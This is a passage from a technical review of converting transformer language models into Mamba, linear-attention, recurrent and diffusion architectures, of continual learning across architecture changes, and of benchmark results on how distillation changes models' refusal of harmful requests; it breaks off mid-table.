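Keeping a quarter of the attention layers instead of half lowers the GSM8K score by 21 points and the HellaSwag score by less than 2. The change evidently preserves the ability to choose a plausible continuation much better than the ability to work through several steps of arithmetic.

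On AlpacaEval, the converted model that kept half its attention layers scored higher than the original. Removing attention is unlikely to have caused the improvement. Much of the performance came from the second and third training stages, which used data from other sources. In a test with Zephyr, the first stage alone gave an MT-Bench score of 5.55, adding either later stage left it at about that level, and adding both raised it to 6.69. If a developer repeats post-training in this way, the converted model may or may not relearn to refuse harmful requests, depending on what the new data contains. The later stages also change the original model's feed-forward weights.

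The copied attention weights were essential. When the researchers started the Mamba layers from random values and kept the rest of the recipe the same, the score on MMLU, a multiple-choice exam in many subjects, fell from 47.98 to 26.21, close to the 25 expected from guessing. *Copy the Same, Distill the Difference* found that copied attention weights could harm image models, so the benefit seems to depend on the model and the training that follows.

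Wang, Paliotta and colleagues later converted Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, using a 70-billion-parameter model as the teacher. The version with Mamba-2 in half of its layers averaged 65.31 on ten benchmarks, slightly above the original's 64.48. Despite the higher average, its score on MMLU, which tests general knowledge, fell from 68.12 to 59.74.

One of the ten benchmarks, TruthfulQA, is at least related to safety, because it tests whether a model avoids common falsehoods. The original model scored 42.67. The converted model scored 40.31 before preference training and 50.22 after it, so the improvement came from the new data and is not evidence that the conversion preserved truthfulness. None of the paper's chat, knowledge or reasoning benchmarks measures refusal.

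### Guiding a student that starts from random weights

The attention-bridge method of Wang, Zhou and colleagues matches Mamba's $B$ and $C$ to the transformer's keys and queries and copies no weights. Strictly, it is a form of distillation, but it is a useful comparison because it shows how well a student model performs without the transformer's weights.

In the main language experiment, the teacher was DistilGPT2, a small transformer, and the student was a Mamba-2 model of similar size. The researchers used 200 million tokens from the OpenWebText dataset to match keys and queries, then 2 or 4 billion to match output probabilities. They measured perplexity on held-out OpenWebText and on two other datasets.

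| Test text | Teacher | Student, 2 billion tokens | Student, 4 billion tokens |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenWebText | 28.2 | 54.4 | 30.1 |
| C4 | 39.7 | 97.3 | 50.1 |
| WikiText | 53.0 | 175.0 | 74.7 |

After training on 4 billion tokens, the student had a perplexity 7% above the teacher's on text like its training data, 26% above on C4 and 41% above on WikiText. A student can therefore come close to its teacher's performance on familiar text while remaining well behind on other text. Harmful requests are likely to be unfamiliar to a student trained this way, although the experiment did not include any.

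The method also works better when the recurrence starts out close to softmax-free attention. With a tenth of the ImageNet training images, matching both $B$ and $C$ gave 43.1% accuracy with Mamba's usual starting values for $A$, and 49.2% when $A$ initially left the state almost unchanged. Adding a stage that matched the two models' hidden activations made the language student worse, raising its perplexity on OpenWebText from 54.4 to 58.6 with the same total number of tokens.

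The student with a billion parameters, trained on a total of 3 billion tokens, scored 31.7 on HellaSwag, compared with 29.4 and 28.9 for two rival methods and 25 for guessing. On WinoGrande, which tests whether a model can work out what a pronoun refers to, it scored 51.9, compared with 50 for guessing. A student of this size evidently needs either much more text or some of the original model's weights. The language tests measured perplexity and multiple-choice accuracy, but not refusal.

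### Learning a substitute for the softmax

*Attention to Mamba* takes another route around the missing softmax. The exponential of a match score is mathematically equal to a plain product,

$$e^{q^\top k} = \phi(q)^\top \phi(k),$$

for a suitable function $\phi$. With $\phi(k_t)$ in place of $k_t$ and $\phi(q_t)$ in place of $q_t$, the recurrence would reproduce attention exactly. The difficulty is that the exact $\phi$ has infinitely many outputs. The recipe therefore trains a one-layer network to approximate it. It also restores the softmax's denominator, by attaching an extra 1 to every value vector so that the same recurrence adds up the weights.

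The first stage uses 1 billion tokens and trains only these small networks, so that each layer's output matches the original's. All the other weights come from Pythia and stay frozen. The second stage adds the remaining parts of a Mamba layer, including the fading of the state, with values that give them no effect at first. It then trains everything except the embeddings (the tables that turn tokens into vectors and back) on another 9 billion tokens. The combined 10 billion tokens are about 3% of the amount Pythia was pretrained on. The scores come from a revised version of the paper, for which the researchers reran every experiment after finding a programming error that had kept the fading from training properly.

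Both stages are necessary. Distilling Pythia directly into an unprepared Mamba model left perplexity above 100. Using all 10 billion tokens on the first stage gave a perplexity of 25.71, and using them all on the second gave 15.74. Using 1 billion on the first and 9 billion on the second lowered it to 14.01, close to the original model's perplexity.

The converted model matched Pythia on some benchmarks, scoring 27.2 against 27.1 on the harder ARC science questions and 40.2 against 39.9 on a test of social situations. It scored lower on HellaSwag, with 42.4 against 47.2, and the largest gap was on Lambada, with 32.7 against 42.1. Lambada tests whether a model can predict the last word of a passage. In about 80% of the passages that word has already appeared, so a model that can look back precisely has a great advantage. Increasing training from 3 to 10 billion tokens lowered perplexity by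 a full point but added less than 2 points on Lambada. This would be expected if the limit comes mainly from the model's fixed-size state and only partly from the amount of training.

The second stage may not preserve safety behaviour, because it trains the converted model on ordinary next-token prediction of web text, without using the original model. This stage makes up nine tenths of the training, and it rewards predicting web text even where the original would have behaved differently. Applying the recipe unchanged to a chat model would probably weaken its refusals. The paper does not test this, since it measures only perplexity and ten benchmarks of language and reasoning, and the original model, Pythia, had no refusal behaviour.

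### Keeping some attention, and larger models

Hybrid models avoid much of the recall problem because their remaining attention layers can still access earlier tokens directly. Wang, Paliotta and colleagues trained converted models on texts of only about 2,000 tokens, then asked them to retrieve a sentence hidden in a long text. With half the attention layers kept, the 3-billion-parameter versions found the sentence every time in texts of up to 10,000 tokens, and the 8-billion versions did so in texts of up to 16,000. This task is much easier than reasoning over a long document because the model has to find only one thing.

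*Network of Theseus (Like the ship)* (Subramaniam, Conwell and colleagues, 2025) cites earlier work in which other groups replaced softmax attention in larger transformers, with 7 to 72 billion parameters, without a considerable effect on performance. This is encouraging for conversion at scale, but an overall performance result can hide losses like the Llama conversion's drop on MMLU. In the conversions with detailed scores, everyday reasoning and fluent conversation recover first. Factual knowledge, multi-step mathematics and recall from the text lag behind, and removing more attention widens the gap.

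### Replacing one module at a time

To soften the shock that an untrained module gives to later layers, Bradbury, Kasanagottu and colleagues (2025), in *Deterministic Continuous Replacement*, run the old and new modules side by side and blend their outputs. If $x$ is the residual stream and $a_{\text{old}}$ and $a_{\text{new}}$ are the outputs of the two modules, the result is

$$x + \alpha\, a_{\text{old}} + (1-\alpha)\, a_{\text{new}} .$$

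The weight $\alpha$ falls from 1 to 0.3 over the first tenth of training and reaches 0 after the second tenth, leaving only the new module active.

An earlier method, BERT-of-Theseus, in effect tosses a coin at each step to decide which module runs. The new module learns only when the coin favours it. If this happens with probability $p$, and $g$ is the gradient the new module receives when it runs, the variance of its gradient is

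$$p \,\mathrm{Var}(g) + p(1-p)\,\lVert \mathbb{E}[g] \rVert^2 .$$

The second term is noise from the coin flip, which a fixed blend removes. It is largest at $p = 0.5$, where it equals a quarter of the squared average gradient.

Bradbury and colleagues tested blending on a small image model by replacing its attention layers with randomly initialised ones. The blended version recovered its accuracy sooner than the alternatives, but all the methods ended at roughly 78% to 80%. The result supports the claim that blending makes a replacement smoother, though the experiment used a single random seed and tested only image classification. Because the architecture stayed the same, the experiment doesn't show whether blending helps when the new module is of a different kind.

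Subramaniam and colleagues made far more drastic changes. In one experiment they replaced every attention layer of GPT-2 with two layers of an Elman network, a simple recurrent design much older than the transformer. They inserted the new modules one by one, training each to match the old activations and retraining all the previously inserted modules each time. They compared activations by how each layer arranges a batch of inputs relative to one another, which works even when two layers differ in form. Finally, they trained the whole network on text.

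GPT-2 had a perplexity of 37.5 on the test text. The converted network had 50.6 with the first similarity measure and 47.4 with the second. With the same amount of computation but no matching, the network had 119.4. The order in which modules were replaced and trained also mattered a lot. With the first similarity measure, replacing everything at once gave 57.7. Training each module separately and assembling them at the end gave 100.9, because the modules had not been trained on one another's output. Freezing each module before starting on the next gave 121.4, because errors in the early modules passed into all the later ones.

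They then repeated the conversion with an untrained GPT-2 as the network to imitate. Perplexity was 58.3 with the first similarity measure and 49.7 with the second, so imitating an untrained network worked almost as well as imitating a trained one. An untrained network has no knowledge of language and no refusals to pass on, only something about how activations are arranged from layer to layer, so the skill must have come from the final training on text. A converted model's good scores may therefore come mostly from retraining, which makes them weak evidence that it has kept the original's particular behaviour. Their tests covered image classification and perplexity, and could not have detected such behaviour.

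Ro and colleagues replace one layer at a time, training it with all the others frozen before going on to the next. This order did worst for GPT-2, but they report 2.3 times faster generation and results comparable to Llama2-7B's on commonsense reasoning, long-document questions and summarization. Linear attention is much closer to ordinary attention than an Elman network is, so each new layer probably passes less error to the next.

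They work in this order because their system converts the model while people are using it. When a server runs short of memory, the system switches layers to their linear versions, starting with those whose replacement does the least damage and giving priority to long requests. It stops when the shortage ends or a measure of quality, such as perplexity, nears a limit.

Llama2-7B has 32 layers, so a request could reach any of 33 versions of the model, depending on how busy the server is. An operator who tested refusals only on the original would not know whether the other 32 still refuse the same requests. The quality limit offers little protection, because a model can stop refusing with hardly any change in perplexity.

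### Converting left-to-right models into diffusion models

Most language models write from left to right, and a mask in each attention layer prevents each position from using later ones. A diffusion language model starts with text in which many or all of the tokens are hidden and fills them in over several steps, in any order, so every position must be able to use the tokens on both sides. *Don't Retrain—Align* (Peng, Fox and colleagues, 2026) converts Qwen3 models of 0.6, 1.7 and 4 billion parameters by removing the mask. This is the smallest of the architectural changes, because the layers stay the same and every weight carries over, but it changes how the model writes more than any of the others.

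During training, they hide a random share of the tokens in each text and the model learns to restore them. A frozen copy of the original reads the same text with nothing hidden. If $h_{\text{new}}$ and $h_{\text{old}}$ are the two models' activations at the same layer and position, the loss is

$$L = L_{\text{restore}} + \lambda \cdot \text{average of } \bigl(1 - \cos(h_{\text{new}}, h_{\text{old}})\bigr),$$

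with the average running over all layers and positions. (They also add a smaller term from earlier work on diffusion models to every run, with or without alignment.) The cosine compares only the direction of the activations. Comparing their size as well, with a squared-error loss, worked less well.

The training data contained about 50 billion tokens, mainly programming instructions, and the models were tested on HumanEval, a set of short programming problems. With alignment, the share of problems solved in at least one of ten attempts rose from 24.9% to 31.0% for the smallest model and from 31.1% to 40.5% for the middle one. The gain depended on $\lambda$. The smallest model solved 22.6% with $\lambda = 1$, 31.0% with $\lambda = 10$ and 29.3% with $\lambda = 20$. As in the ImageNet experiments with the attention bridge, some alignment with the original model helps, but too much interferes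 with the new design.

Peng and colleagues compare their 4-billion-parameter model with Dream, a 7-billion-parameter diffusion model also developed from a left-to-right model. On the programming test HumanEval, their model solved 61.6% of the problems when given ten attempts, and Dream solved 59.2%. With one attempt, their model solved 30.5% and Dream 56.7%. On MBPP, another programming test, their model solved 37.0% with ten attempts and Dream 56.2%. The claim that their model matches larger ones is therefore supported only by the ten-attempt HumanEval result. Both models are diffusion models, so these comparisons also do not show how much programming ability the Qwen3 originals lost in conversion.

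With the number of training steps fixed, converting the model with a random sample of 0.8 billion tokens gave better results than using the full 50 billion. Freezing the embeddings and feed-forward layers made training up to twice as fast and slightly improved the scores. Freezing the feed-forward layers may help safety, since Weng and colleagues found that refusal mostly forms there. But the programming tests contain no requests that call for refusal. A diffusion model can also generate the end of an answer before the beginning, so the frozen layers would have to produce a refusal under conditions they were not trained for.

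## Continual learning when the architecture changes between tasks

The conversions above are meant to reproduce a finished model. Often a developer also wants the new model to learn something the old one could not do, and may no longer have the data that taught the old one. Continual learning is the study of how to train a network on one task after another when the earlier data may be unavailable. Refusal can be treated as one of the earlier tasks, since a developer who converts another company's open model usually has its weights but not its safety training data.

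### Catastrophic forgetting and its remedies

Training on a new task changes weights that older tasks relied on, so the network can lose much of its earlier ability. Researchers call this catastrophic forgetting. Li, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *LibContinual*, trace it to what the engineer is able to compute. After $T$ tasks, the ideal weights $\theta$ would minimise the total loss

$$\sum_{t=1}^{T} \mathbb{E}_{(x,y)\sim D_t}\bigl[\mathcal{L}(f_\theta(x), y)\bigr],$$

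where $f_\theta$ is the network and $D_t$ is the data of task $t$. Without the old data, the engineer can compute only the last term. Training lowers that term, and nothing stops the others from rising.

One remedy is to penalise changes to the weights that mattered most for earlier tasks. Elastic weight consolidation, a well-known method of this kind, adds a penalty to the new task's loss:

$$L(\theta) = L_{\text{new}}(\theta) + \frac{\lambda}{2}\sum_i F_i\,(\theta_i - \theta_i^{\text{old}})^2 .$$

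Here $F_i$ estimates how important weight $i$ was to the old tasks, and $\lambda$ sets the strength of the penalty. The formula compares each weight with the old weight at the same index, so it fails when the architecture changes. Even if two networks have the same number of weights, weight 500 may belong to an image filter in one and an attention matrix in the other, so the difference between their values is meaningless.

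Replay mixes stored examples of earlier tasks into the training data for a new task. It works across architectures because any network can learn from the examples, but the developer has to keep them. *Heterogeneous Continual Learning* (Madaan, Yin and colleagues, 2023) notes that privacy rules often prevent developers from keeping such data, for instance medical images of earlier patients.

Distillation can also preserve performance on earlier tasks, with the old network as the teacher. It needs only the old network's outputs on some set of inputs, which can come from the new task, so it works even when the new network has a different architecture.

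Other methods leave the old weights unchanged and add new modules. *Parameter-Efficient Continual Fine-Tuning* (2025), a survey, describes an early example, Progressive Networks, which adds an identical sub-network for each task and links it to the earlier ones through adapters. This prevents forgetting, but the old network has to stay in place and keep running, so the method doesn't help a developer who wants an architecture that is cheaper to run.

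Some architectures forget more than others. In *Architecture Matters in Continual Learning*, Mirzadeh, Chaudhry and colleagues (2022) trained image classifiers with different architectures on Split CIFAR-100, which divides a dataset of small photographs into 20 tasks of five classes each. After the last task, their widest plain convolutional network had an average accuracy of 76.8% across all 20, while ResNet-18, which has shortcuts between layers, had 45.0%. The plain network's accuracy on each task had fallen by an average of 4.7 points from its best, and ResNet-18's had fallen by 36.8. Wide ResNets learned new tasks best but then lost 32 to 41 points.

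Each network in that study kept one architecture throughout, so the results don't measure what a model loses when its architecture is replaced. They do suggest that a new architecture can make a model forget more in later training, even if the replacement itself goes well.

### Passing knowledge through a series of architectures

Madaan and colleagues were, to their knowledge, the first to study continual learning with a series of different architectures. Whenever the architecture changes, the new network starts from random weights and has to learn about earlier tasks by distillation from the previous network, the only one they keep. Distillation usually goes from a large network to a smaller one, but here the teacher has the older, weaker architecture.

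If $x$ is an image from the new task and $y$ its label, the loss is

$$L = \ell\bigl(f^{t}(x),\, y(\psi)\bigr) + \alpha\,\mathrm{KL}\bigl(p^{t}(\tau),\, p^{t-1}(\tau)\bigr).$$

The term $\ell$ trains the new network $f^t$ on the new task. The KL term keeps its output probabilities $p^t$ close to those of the previous network, $p^{t-1}$, both computed at temperature $\tau$. The constant $\alpha$ sets the balance between learning the new task and retaining what the previous network learned.

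The label $y(\psi) = (1-\psi)\,y + \psi/C$ is a softened version of the true label $y$, where $C$ is the number of classes. With five classes and $\psi = 0.1$, the target for the right answer falls from 1 to 0.92, and the target for each wrong answer rises from 0 to 0.02. This softening is meant to make the network a better teacher later.

How the distillation was done affected accuracy more than softening the labels did. On a five-task benchmark made from CIFAR-10, a dataset with ten classes, distillation from outputs computed in advance gave 83.4% accuracy. Showing both networks the same randomly altered copy of each image raised this to 91.8%, and softening the labels raised it further to 93.1%.

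If the old network learned to recognise cars and the new task contains only cats, the new images may reveal little about what the old network knows. Madaan and colleagues therefore synthesise images of the old classes from the old network itself. They look for an image $\tilde{x}$ that minimises

$$\ell\bigl(f^{t-1}(\tilde{x}),\, \tilde{y}\bigr) + a\,R_{\text{noise}}(\tilde{x}) + b\,R_{\text{size}}(\tilde{x}) + c\,R_{\text{stats}}(\tilde{x}),$$

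where $\tilde{y}$ is an old class and the constants $a$, $b$ and $c$ set the strength of the last three terms. They start with a real image from the new task, say a cat, and adjust its pixels over 500 steps so that the old network will classify it as a car. The terms $R_{\text{noise}}$ and $R_{\text{size}}$ discourage noisy and extreme pixel values.

The last term, $R_{\text{stats}}$, pushes the synthesised images to produce activations with statistics similar to those from the old training data. Many image networks store the mean and variance of these activations in their batch normalization layers, which rescale activations. An earlier method, DeepInversion, starts from random noise. Starting from a real image instead makes the process four times faster. The loss then includes another KL term, which compares the new and old networks on the synthesised images.

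Synthesizing examples for replay requires the old network's weights, but those weights don't have to correspond to the new network's. This method would be hard to apply directly to language models, because text consists of separate tokens that can't change gradually, and transformers normally have no batch normalization. But a language model can write its own examples for replay.

### What survived in the experiments

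For Split CIFAR-100, Madaan and colleagues used nine architectures in the order they were developed. LeNet, AlexNet, VGG, InceptionNet, ResNet, ResNeXt, DenseNet and SENet each learned two tasks, and RegNet learned the last four. The table compares this series with a single fixed architecture. At test time, the network was told which task each image came from, so it only had to choose among five classes. DER++ is a replay method, which stored 200 examples here. Forgetting is the average drop from the best accuracy on each task.

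| Method | Fixed: accuracy | Fixed: forgetting | Changing: accuracy | Changing: forgetting |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain fine-tuning | 40.1% | 53.6 | 27.1% | 64.5 |
| DER++ | 69.0% | 23.1 | 54.8% | 35.2 |
| Distillation | 87.1% | 4.3 | 69.0% | 21.5 |
| Distillation with 200 stored examples | 80.4% | 10.8 | 74.0% | 16.4 |
| Distillation with synthesised images | 88.3% | 2.0 | 76.4% | 12.3 |

Plain fine-tuning kept very little when the architecture changed, given that guessing gives 20% accuracy. Distillation with synthesised images did best in both settings, but its forgetting rose about sixfold. Ordinary distillation lost 18 points of accuracy when the architecture changed, and adding synthesised images recovered about 7 of those points. On the CIFAR-10 benchmark, however, adding them lowered accuracy from 93.1% to 90.3%.

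Some of the drop may have causes other than forgetting. The researchers did not tune the training for each architecture, and they note that some newer designs performed below their potential. The comparison therefore does not separate forgetting from how well each new network suited the data.

Repeated replacement is harder than a single replacement because each network learns only from the one before it. If each replacement preserved 95% of what the previous network had learned about a task, about 66% would remain after eight replacements. A developer who distils each new release from the last one could lose a safety behaviour even if the loss at each step looked minor.

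Accuracy was much lower when the network had to classify each image among all 100 classes without a label for the image's task. Distillation with synthesised images scored 15.9% with changing architectures, and distillation with stored examples scored 21.0%. A ResNet18 trained on all the tasks together scored 70.3%. Testing without task labels is closer to how people use a language model, since a harmful request does not come with a label for the part of the training that applies.

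Madaan and colleagues also tested a change from a convolutional network to a transformer. ResNet18 learned five CIFAR-10 classes, and then Swin-T, a vision transformer, learned the other five. With distillation, Swin-T averaged 88.8% accuracy over both tasks, compared with 69.1% for DER++ and 55.5% for plain fine-tuning. Under fine-tuning, accuracy on the original task fell by 77.7 points to at most 22.3%, which is about chance level.

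Accuracy on the original task fell by 11 points after the architecture changed, a loss that an operator who relied on the old network would notice. Distillation seems to have passed on as much as the new architecture could learn from this data, since a Swin-T trained on both tasks together scored 88.7%. A ResNet18 trained the same way scored 98.3%, and the researchers attribute the difference to vision transformers' need for more data.

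All of these networks are small image classifiers that work with pictures 32 or 64 pixels wide. They trained for 200 passes over each task, and each benchmark divided a single dataset into tasks. Li, Liu and colleagues found that many continual-learning methods do significantly worse when each example is available only once or when a task mixes unrelated classes. They did not test architecture changes, but the numbers in the table are probably optimistic for the same reasons.

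### Whether changing the weights is enough

Most developers change an architecture to gain speed or accuracy, but Hahn and Raghavan (2026) argue in *The Effect of Architecture During Continual Learning* that continual learning can also require a change. Each task has a region of weights that give an acceptable loss, and a network that handles every task must have weights where all these regions overlap. The overlap shrinks as the tasks differ more, and eventually it may disappear. They propose adding neurons to the network to enlarge the overlap.

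Their formal argument concerns how much the total loss over all tasks so far can change from one task to the next. Let $M_0$ be the largest possible loss and $\delta$ a measure of how much successive tasks differ. With a fixed architecture, their upper bound on the change at each step is

$$M_0\,\delta - G_w,$$

where $G_w$ is a squared term that measures how strongly the loss responds to the weights. If the architecture can change too, the bound becomes

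$$M_0\,\delta - G_w - G_\psi,$$

where $G_\psi$ is the same kind of term for the architecture. Since $G_\psi$ is positive, the second bound is lower.

This doesn't prove that changing the weights alone must fail. Lowering the upper bound on the change in the loss doesn't guarantee a smaller change, and the loss with a fixed architecture may be well below its bound. The proof shows only that changing the architecture "may" bring the change below the desired level. The claim is still plausible for added neurons, because a wider network can compute anything the narrower one can by ignoring the extra neurons.

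Their method for moving knowledge between weight matrices of different sizes is more directly useful for replacement. If $W$ is an old weight matrix, the new one starts as

$$W' = A\,W B^\top .$$

Suppose a layer grows from 128 inputs and 128 outputs to 256 of each. $A$ and $B$ then each have 256 rows and 128 columns, so their product with $W$ has the required 256 rows and 256 columns. The engineer initializes $A$ and $B$ randomly, freezes $W$, trains $A$ and $B$ on the task data, and then uses $W'$ as the starting weights for ordinary training. $W'$ initially has a rank of at most 128, so at first the larger layer cannot use more independent directions than the old one could.

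Hahn and Raghavan's method needs an old matrix for every new one. They change only the number of neurons and the size of image filters, so the layer types stay the same. If a state-space layer replaced attention, for example, their method could not supply the part that controls how quickly earlier inputs fade, because attention has no corresponding matrix.

In experiments on small networks trained to reproduce ten sine curves in sequence, with replay in every condition, transferring knowledge reduced error much more than changing the architecture did. The average squared error was 0.0256 with a fixed architecture, 0.0251 with a new architecture and random weights, and 0.0156 with a new architecture and transferred weights. The transfer step also gave the network additional training. No test applied the same step to a fixed architecture, so it is unclear how much of the improvement required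 a change of architecture.

The other results were mixed. On two tasks made from handwritten digits, accuracy was 94.5% with transfer and 92.8% with a fixed architecture. On ten digit tasks, performance dropped sharply at the fourth, whose images were heavily rotated and distorted, although training $A$ and $B$ for longer reduced the drop. On synthetic graphs, transfer raised average accuracy from 79.4% to 89.3% but increased forgetting from 0.5 to 3.6 points. The abstract claims improvements of up to two orders of magnitude, far more than the 39% reduction in error on the ten sine curves.

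### Forgetting in language models

Researchers have recently tried to reduce forgetting in language models by training them on their own answers. In *RL's Razor*, Shenfeld, Pari and Agrawal (2025) compared reinforcement learning, which rewards a model's good answers, with supervised fine-tuning, which trains it to copy answers from a dataset. The two did about equally well on the new task, but reinforcement learning preserved earlier abilities significantly better. Forgetting depended on how far the model's output probabilities on the new task had moved from the original model's, measured by KL divergence. Reinforcement learning tends to find a solution close to the original model, whereas fine-tuning can end up far from it.

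Reinforcement learning requires a way to score answers, but developers often have only examples of good ones. Shenfeld, Damani and colleagues (2026), in *Self-Distillation Enables Continual Learning*, solve this with on-policy distillation in which one model is both teacher and student. Both are given the question, but the teacher is also given an expert's answer. The student gradually learns to answer as if it had been given the expert's answer too.

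They show that this amounts to reinforcement learning with the reward

$$r = \log \pi(y \mid x, c) - \log \pi(y \mid x),$$

where $\pi$ is the model, $x$ the question, $y$ the student's answer and $c$ the expert's example. An answer that becomes twice as probable when the example is present earns a reward of $\log 2$, or about 0.69.

Self-distillation depends on the teacher being both good at the task and close to the original model. On a test of choosing the right software tool, Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct solved 42% of the problems alone and all of them when shown an expert's answer. When shown the answer, the model had a KL divergence of 0.68 from the original, compared with 1.26 for a model fine-tuned on the expert answers. When trained on three skills in sequence (science questions, tool use and medical reasoning), the self-distilled model learned each one while keeping the others. With supervised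 fine-tuning, performance on each skill dropped once training on the next began.

*Reinforcement Learning via Self-Distillation* (2026) compares a similar method with ordinary fine-tuning on teacher-written answers. The fine-tuned model learned less of a new programming task and forgot more. Both methods used the same kind of teacher, so the result supports the view that it matters who writes the training text.

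With some teachers, however, on-policy training doesn't prevent forgetting. In *OPDArena*, Xu, Ye and colleagues (2026) trained five Qwen base models on mathematics problems and tested them on five mathematics benchmarks and seven general ones. The table gives average accuracy for Qwen2.5-7B. In its last three rows, the student wrote the answers and a teacher scored them.

| Training | Mathematics | General tests |
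|---|---|---|
| None | 26.08 | 49.82 |
| Supervised fine-tuning | 35.87 | 45.32 |
| Reinforcement learning | 32.56 | 50.06 |
| Teacher: Qwen3-8B base model | 24.17 | 47.13 |
| Teacher: own copy after supervised fine-tuning | 28.29 | 47.11 |
| Teacher: own copy after reinforcement learning | 32.25 | 49.59 |

Qwen3-8B scored 31.32 in mathematics and 51.37 on the general tests, higher than the student on both, but distilling from it lowered both of the student's scores. A copy of the student trained with reinforcement learning was a much better teacher.

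To explain this, Xu and colleagues measured how much the student's predictions changed on general text per unit of change on mathematics. The ratio was 1.65 with Qwen3-8B as the teacher and 0.11 with a reinforcement-trained copy of the student. They suggest that a teacher with different pretraining differs from the student in many general tendencies, and that matching these on mathematics problems also changes the student elsewhere. Consistent with this, giving a larger base teacher extra mathematics training lowered the ratio.

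This is discouraging for replacement, where the teacher and student often have different pretraining. In these studies, "forgetting" means that the student loses its own earlier abilities, but an operator who replaces a model wants to keep the abilities of the old model, which is the teacher. Training on mathematics problems did not transfer Qwen3-8B's better general performance to the student. If refusal behaves similarly, training on ordinary prompts would not transfer a teacher's refusals either, though base models cannot test this.

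None of these language-model experiments changes the kind of layer. *Self-Distillation for Supervised Fine-Tuning* (2026) defines self-distillation as training with a teacher that is the same model, an earlier version of it, or the same model with a different input, so the architecture normally stays the same. Lan and colleagues come closer to a test across architectures by converting Qwen3 transformers into hybrids, a process they describe as on-policy. But they aimed to recover the original model's abilities and did not teach the converted model a series of new tasks.

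Self-distillation should work less well if the student has a new architecture and random weights, because the student would then start far from the teacher. A well-converted model starts much closer to the original. A developer could therefore convert the model first, check what it has kept, and only then teach it new skills, using the converted model as its own teacher. Self-distillation could help protect the refusals that survived the conversion, but it could not restore any that the teacher had already lost.

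## What distillation does to refusal

Researchers who measure refusal before and after distillation usually start with a student that already refuses, because it is a small chat model that its developer has safety-trained. The teacher is normally a larger chat model. An operator replacing the teacher needs to know how the distilled student compares with it, but a researcher studying the effect of distillation has to compare the student with its own earlier version.

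Comparing the student with its teacher can give quite a different answer from comparing it with itself before distillation. Budathoki, Dhakal and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding the Role of Prompt Template in Knowledge Distillation for Safety Alignment*, distilled Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct into Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct and tested both on SORRY-Bench, a set of unsafe requests in 44 categories. The teacher fulfilled 13.3% of the requests. The student fulfilled 26.7% before distillation and 30.9% afterwards. An operator who replaced this teacher with this student would see the share of unsafe requests fulfilled rise by 17.6 points, but distillation accounts for only 4.2 of those points.

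The students in the experiments below are all transformers, and so are the teachers, except perhaps o1-mini, whose architecture OpenAI has not published. The results therefore show how training on another model's outputs affects refusal, but not what further effect a new kind of layer would have.

### Training on a teacher's refusals

A developer who wants a student to refuse can train it on the teacher's refusals. Zhang, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Response-Based Knowledge Distillation for Multilingual Jailbreak Prevention Unwittingly Compromises Safety*, tried this with OpenAI's reasoning model o1-mini as the teacher. They sent it 28,190 prompts in ten languages, designed to draw out unsafe answers, and trained Llama-3-8B-Instruct, Gemma-2-2B-IT and Qwen3-8B on its replies.

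They trained adapters and left the original weights frozen, a method called low-rank adaptation (LoRA). If $W_0$ is one of the model's weight matrices, the adapted layer uses

$$W = W_0 + BA,$$

where $A$ and $B$ are two thin matrices that training adjusts. At rank 16, the setting used here, the adapters for a matrix of 4,096 by 4,096 contain 131,072 numbers, compared with 16.8 million in the matrix itself. Over the whole model, they trained about 0.5% of the parameters.

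The test used a different set of 3,150 harmful prompts, also in ten languages. GPT-4o judged each answer as safe, unsafe or invalid (incoherent or irrelevant). The teacher's attack success rate was 3.1%. The table gives the students' attack success rates and GSM8K maths scores, all as percentages.

| Student | Measure | Before | After all replies | After simple refusals only |
|---|---|---|---|---|
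| Llama-3-8B | Attack success | 12.5 | 13.9 | 5.9 |
| | GSM8K | 70.4 | 62.6 | 61.5 |
| Gemma-2-2B | Attack success | 5.0 | 21.6 | 12.0 |
| | GSM8K | 60.6 | 53.0 | 55.3 |
| Qwen3-8B | Attack success | 5.7 | 8.3 | 4.0 |
| | GSM8K | 92.1 | 87.5 | 87.7 |

After training on all of o1-mini's replies, Gemma gave unsafe answers to about 680 of the prompts, up from about 160. When Zhang and colleagues repeated the training with other random seeds, an average of 19.7% of Gemma's answers and 8.6% of Qwen's were unsafe, both significantly higher than before training. Llama's small rise could be due to chance, although Llama gave fewer safe answers and more invalid ones.

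Training all of Gemma's weights instead of using adapters still brought it to 19.8%, so the adapters did not cause the increased vulnerability. Three larger students, with 12 to 14 billion parameters, also became more vulnerable, by 0.9 to 8.4 points.

Another model classified 57% of o1-mini's replies as simple refusals and 33% as "boundary" replies, which are safe but come close to harmful material. Some steer through an unsafe role-play, for instance, or discuss a controversial piece of history. When the students trained on simple refusals alone (last column of the table), Llama and Qwen became safer than they had been at the start, and Gemma's increase shrank from 16.6 points to 7.

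Discussing a dangerous subject safely takes judgement that the student may not have. The student could learn to engage with such prompts without learning where o1-mini would stop. This seems the most likely reason for the difference between the two datasets, but the set of simple refusals was also smaller, so the students may have changed less because they trained on less data. Training on an equally small random sample of the replies would show which explanation is right.

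Part of Qwen's increase came from its answers becoming usable. Before training, 87% of its answers in Swahili were invalid, and it scored well partly for that reason. After training, fewer were invalid and more were unsafe. This does not explain Gemma's result, because Gemma's attack success also rose from 2.9% to 16.9% in Chinese, Italian and Vietnamese, the test's high-resource languages.

### Training on harmless tasks

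Developers more often distil a model for its ordinary skills, using data with no harmful prompts in it. Budathoki and colleagues did this with Dolly, a set of general instructions and reference answers, of which they used 11,435 for training. Besides the Llama pair, they distilled Gemma-2-9B into Gemma-2-2B and Qwen2.5-7B into Qwen2.5-3B, all of them instruction-trained models. They trained adapters only, with the loss

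$$L = (1-\alpha)\,L_{\text{answers}} + \alpha\,L_{\text{teacher}}, \qquad \alpha = 0.5 .$$

The first term trains the student to predict the reference answers. The second is the forward KL divergence from the teacher's probabilities.

Budathoki and colleagues were mainly interested in the chat template, the special markers that chat software adds to a conversation to show where the user's and the model's turns begin and end. Developers use the same markers in safety training, so a model may come to associate them with refusing. The researchers trained one version of each student with the markers and another with the same instructions as plain text. They tested every version with the markers, as users would normally encounter it.

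HarmBench is a second set of harmful requests. The task score is the average ROUGE-L over four sets of instructions. ROUGE-L measures how much a model's wording overlaps with a reference answer.

| Student | Measure | Before | Distilled in plain text | Distilled with chat template |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.2-3B | SORRY-Bench | 26.7% | 27.4% | 30.9% |
| | HarmBench | 12.2% | 29.8% | 39.8% |
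| | Task score | 19.8 | 24.8 | 29.0 |
| Gemma-2-2B | SORRY-Bench | 16.0% | 19.2% | 51.4% |
| | HarmBench | 11.6% | 14.3% | 19.6% |
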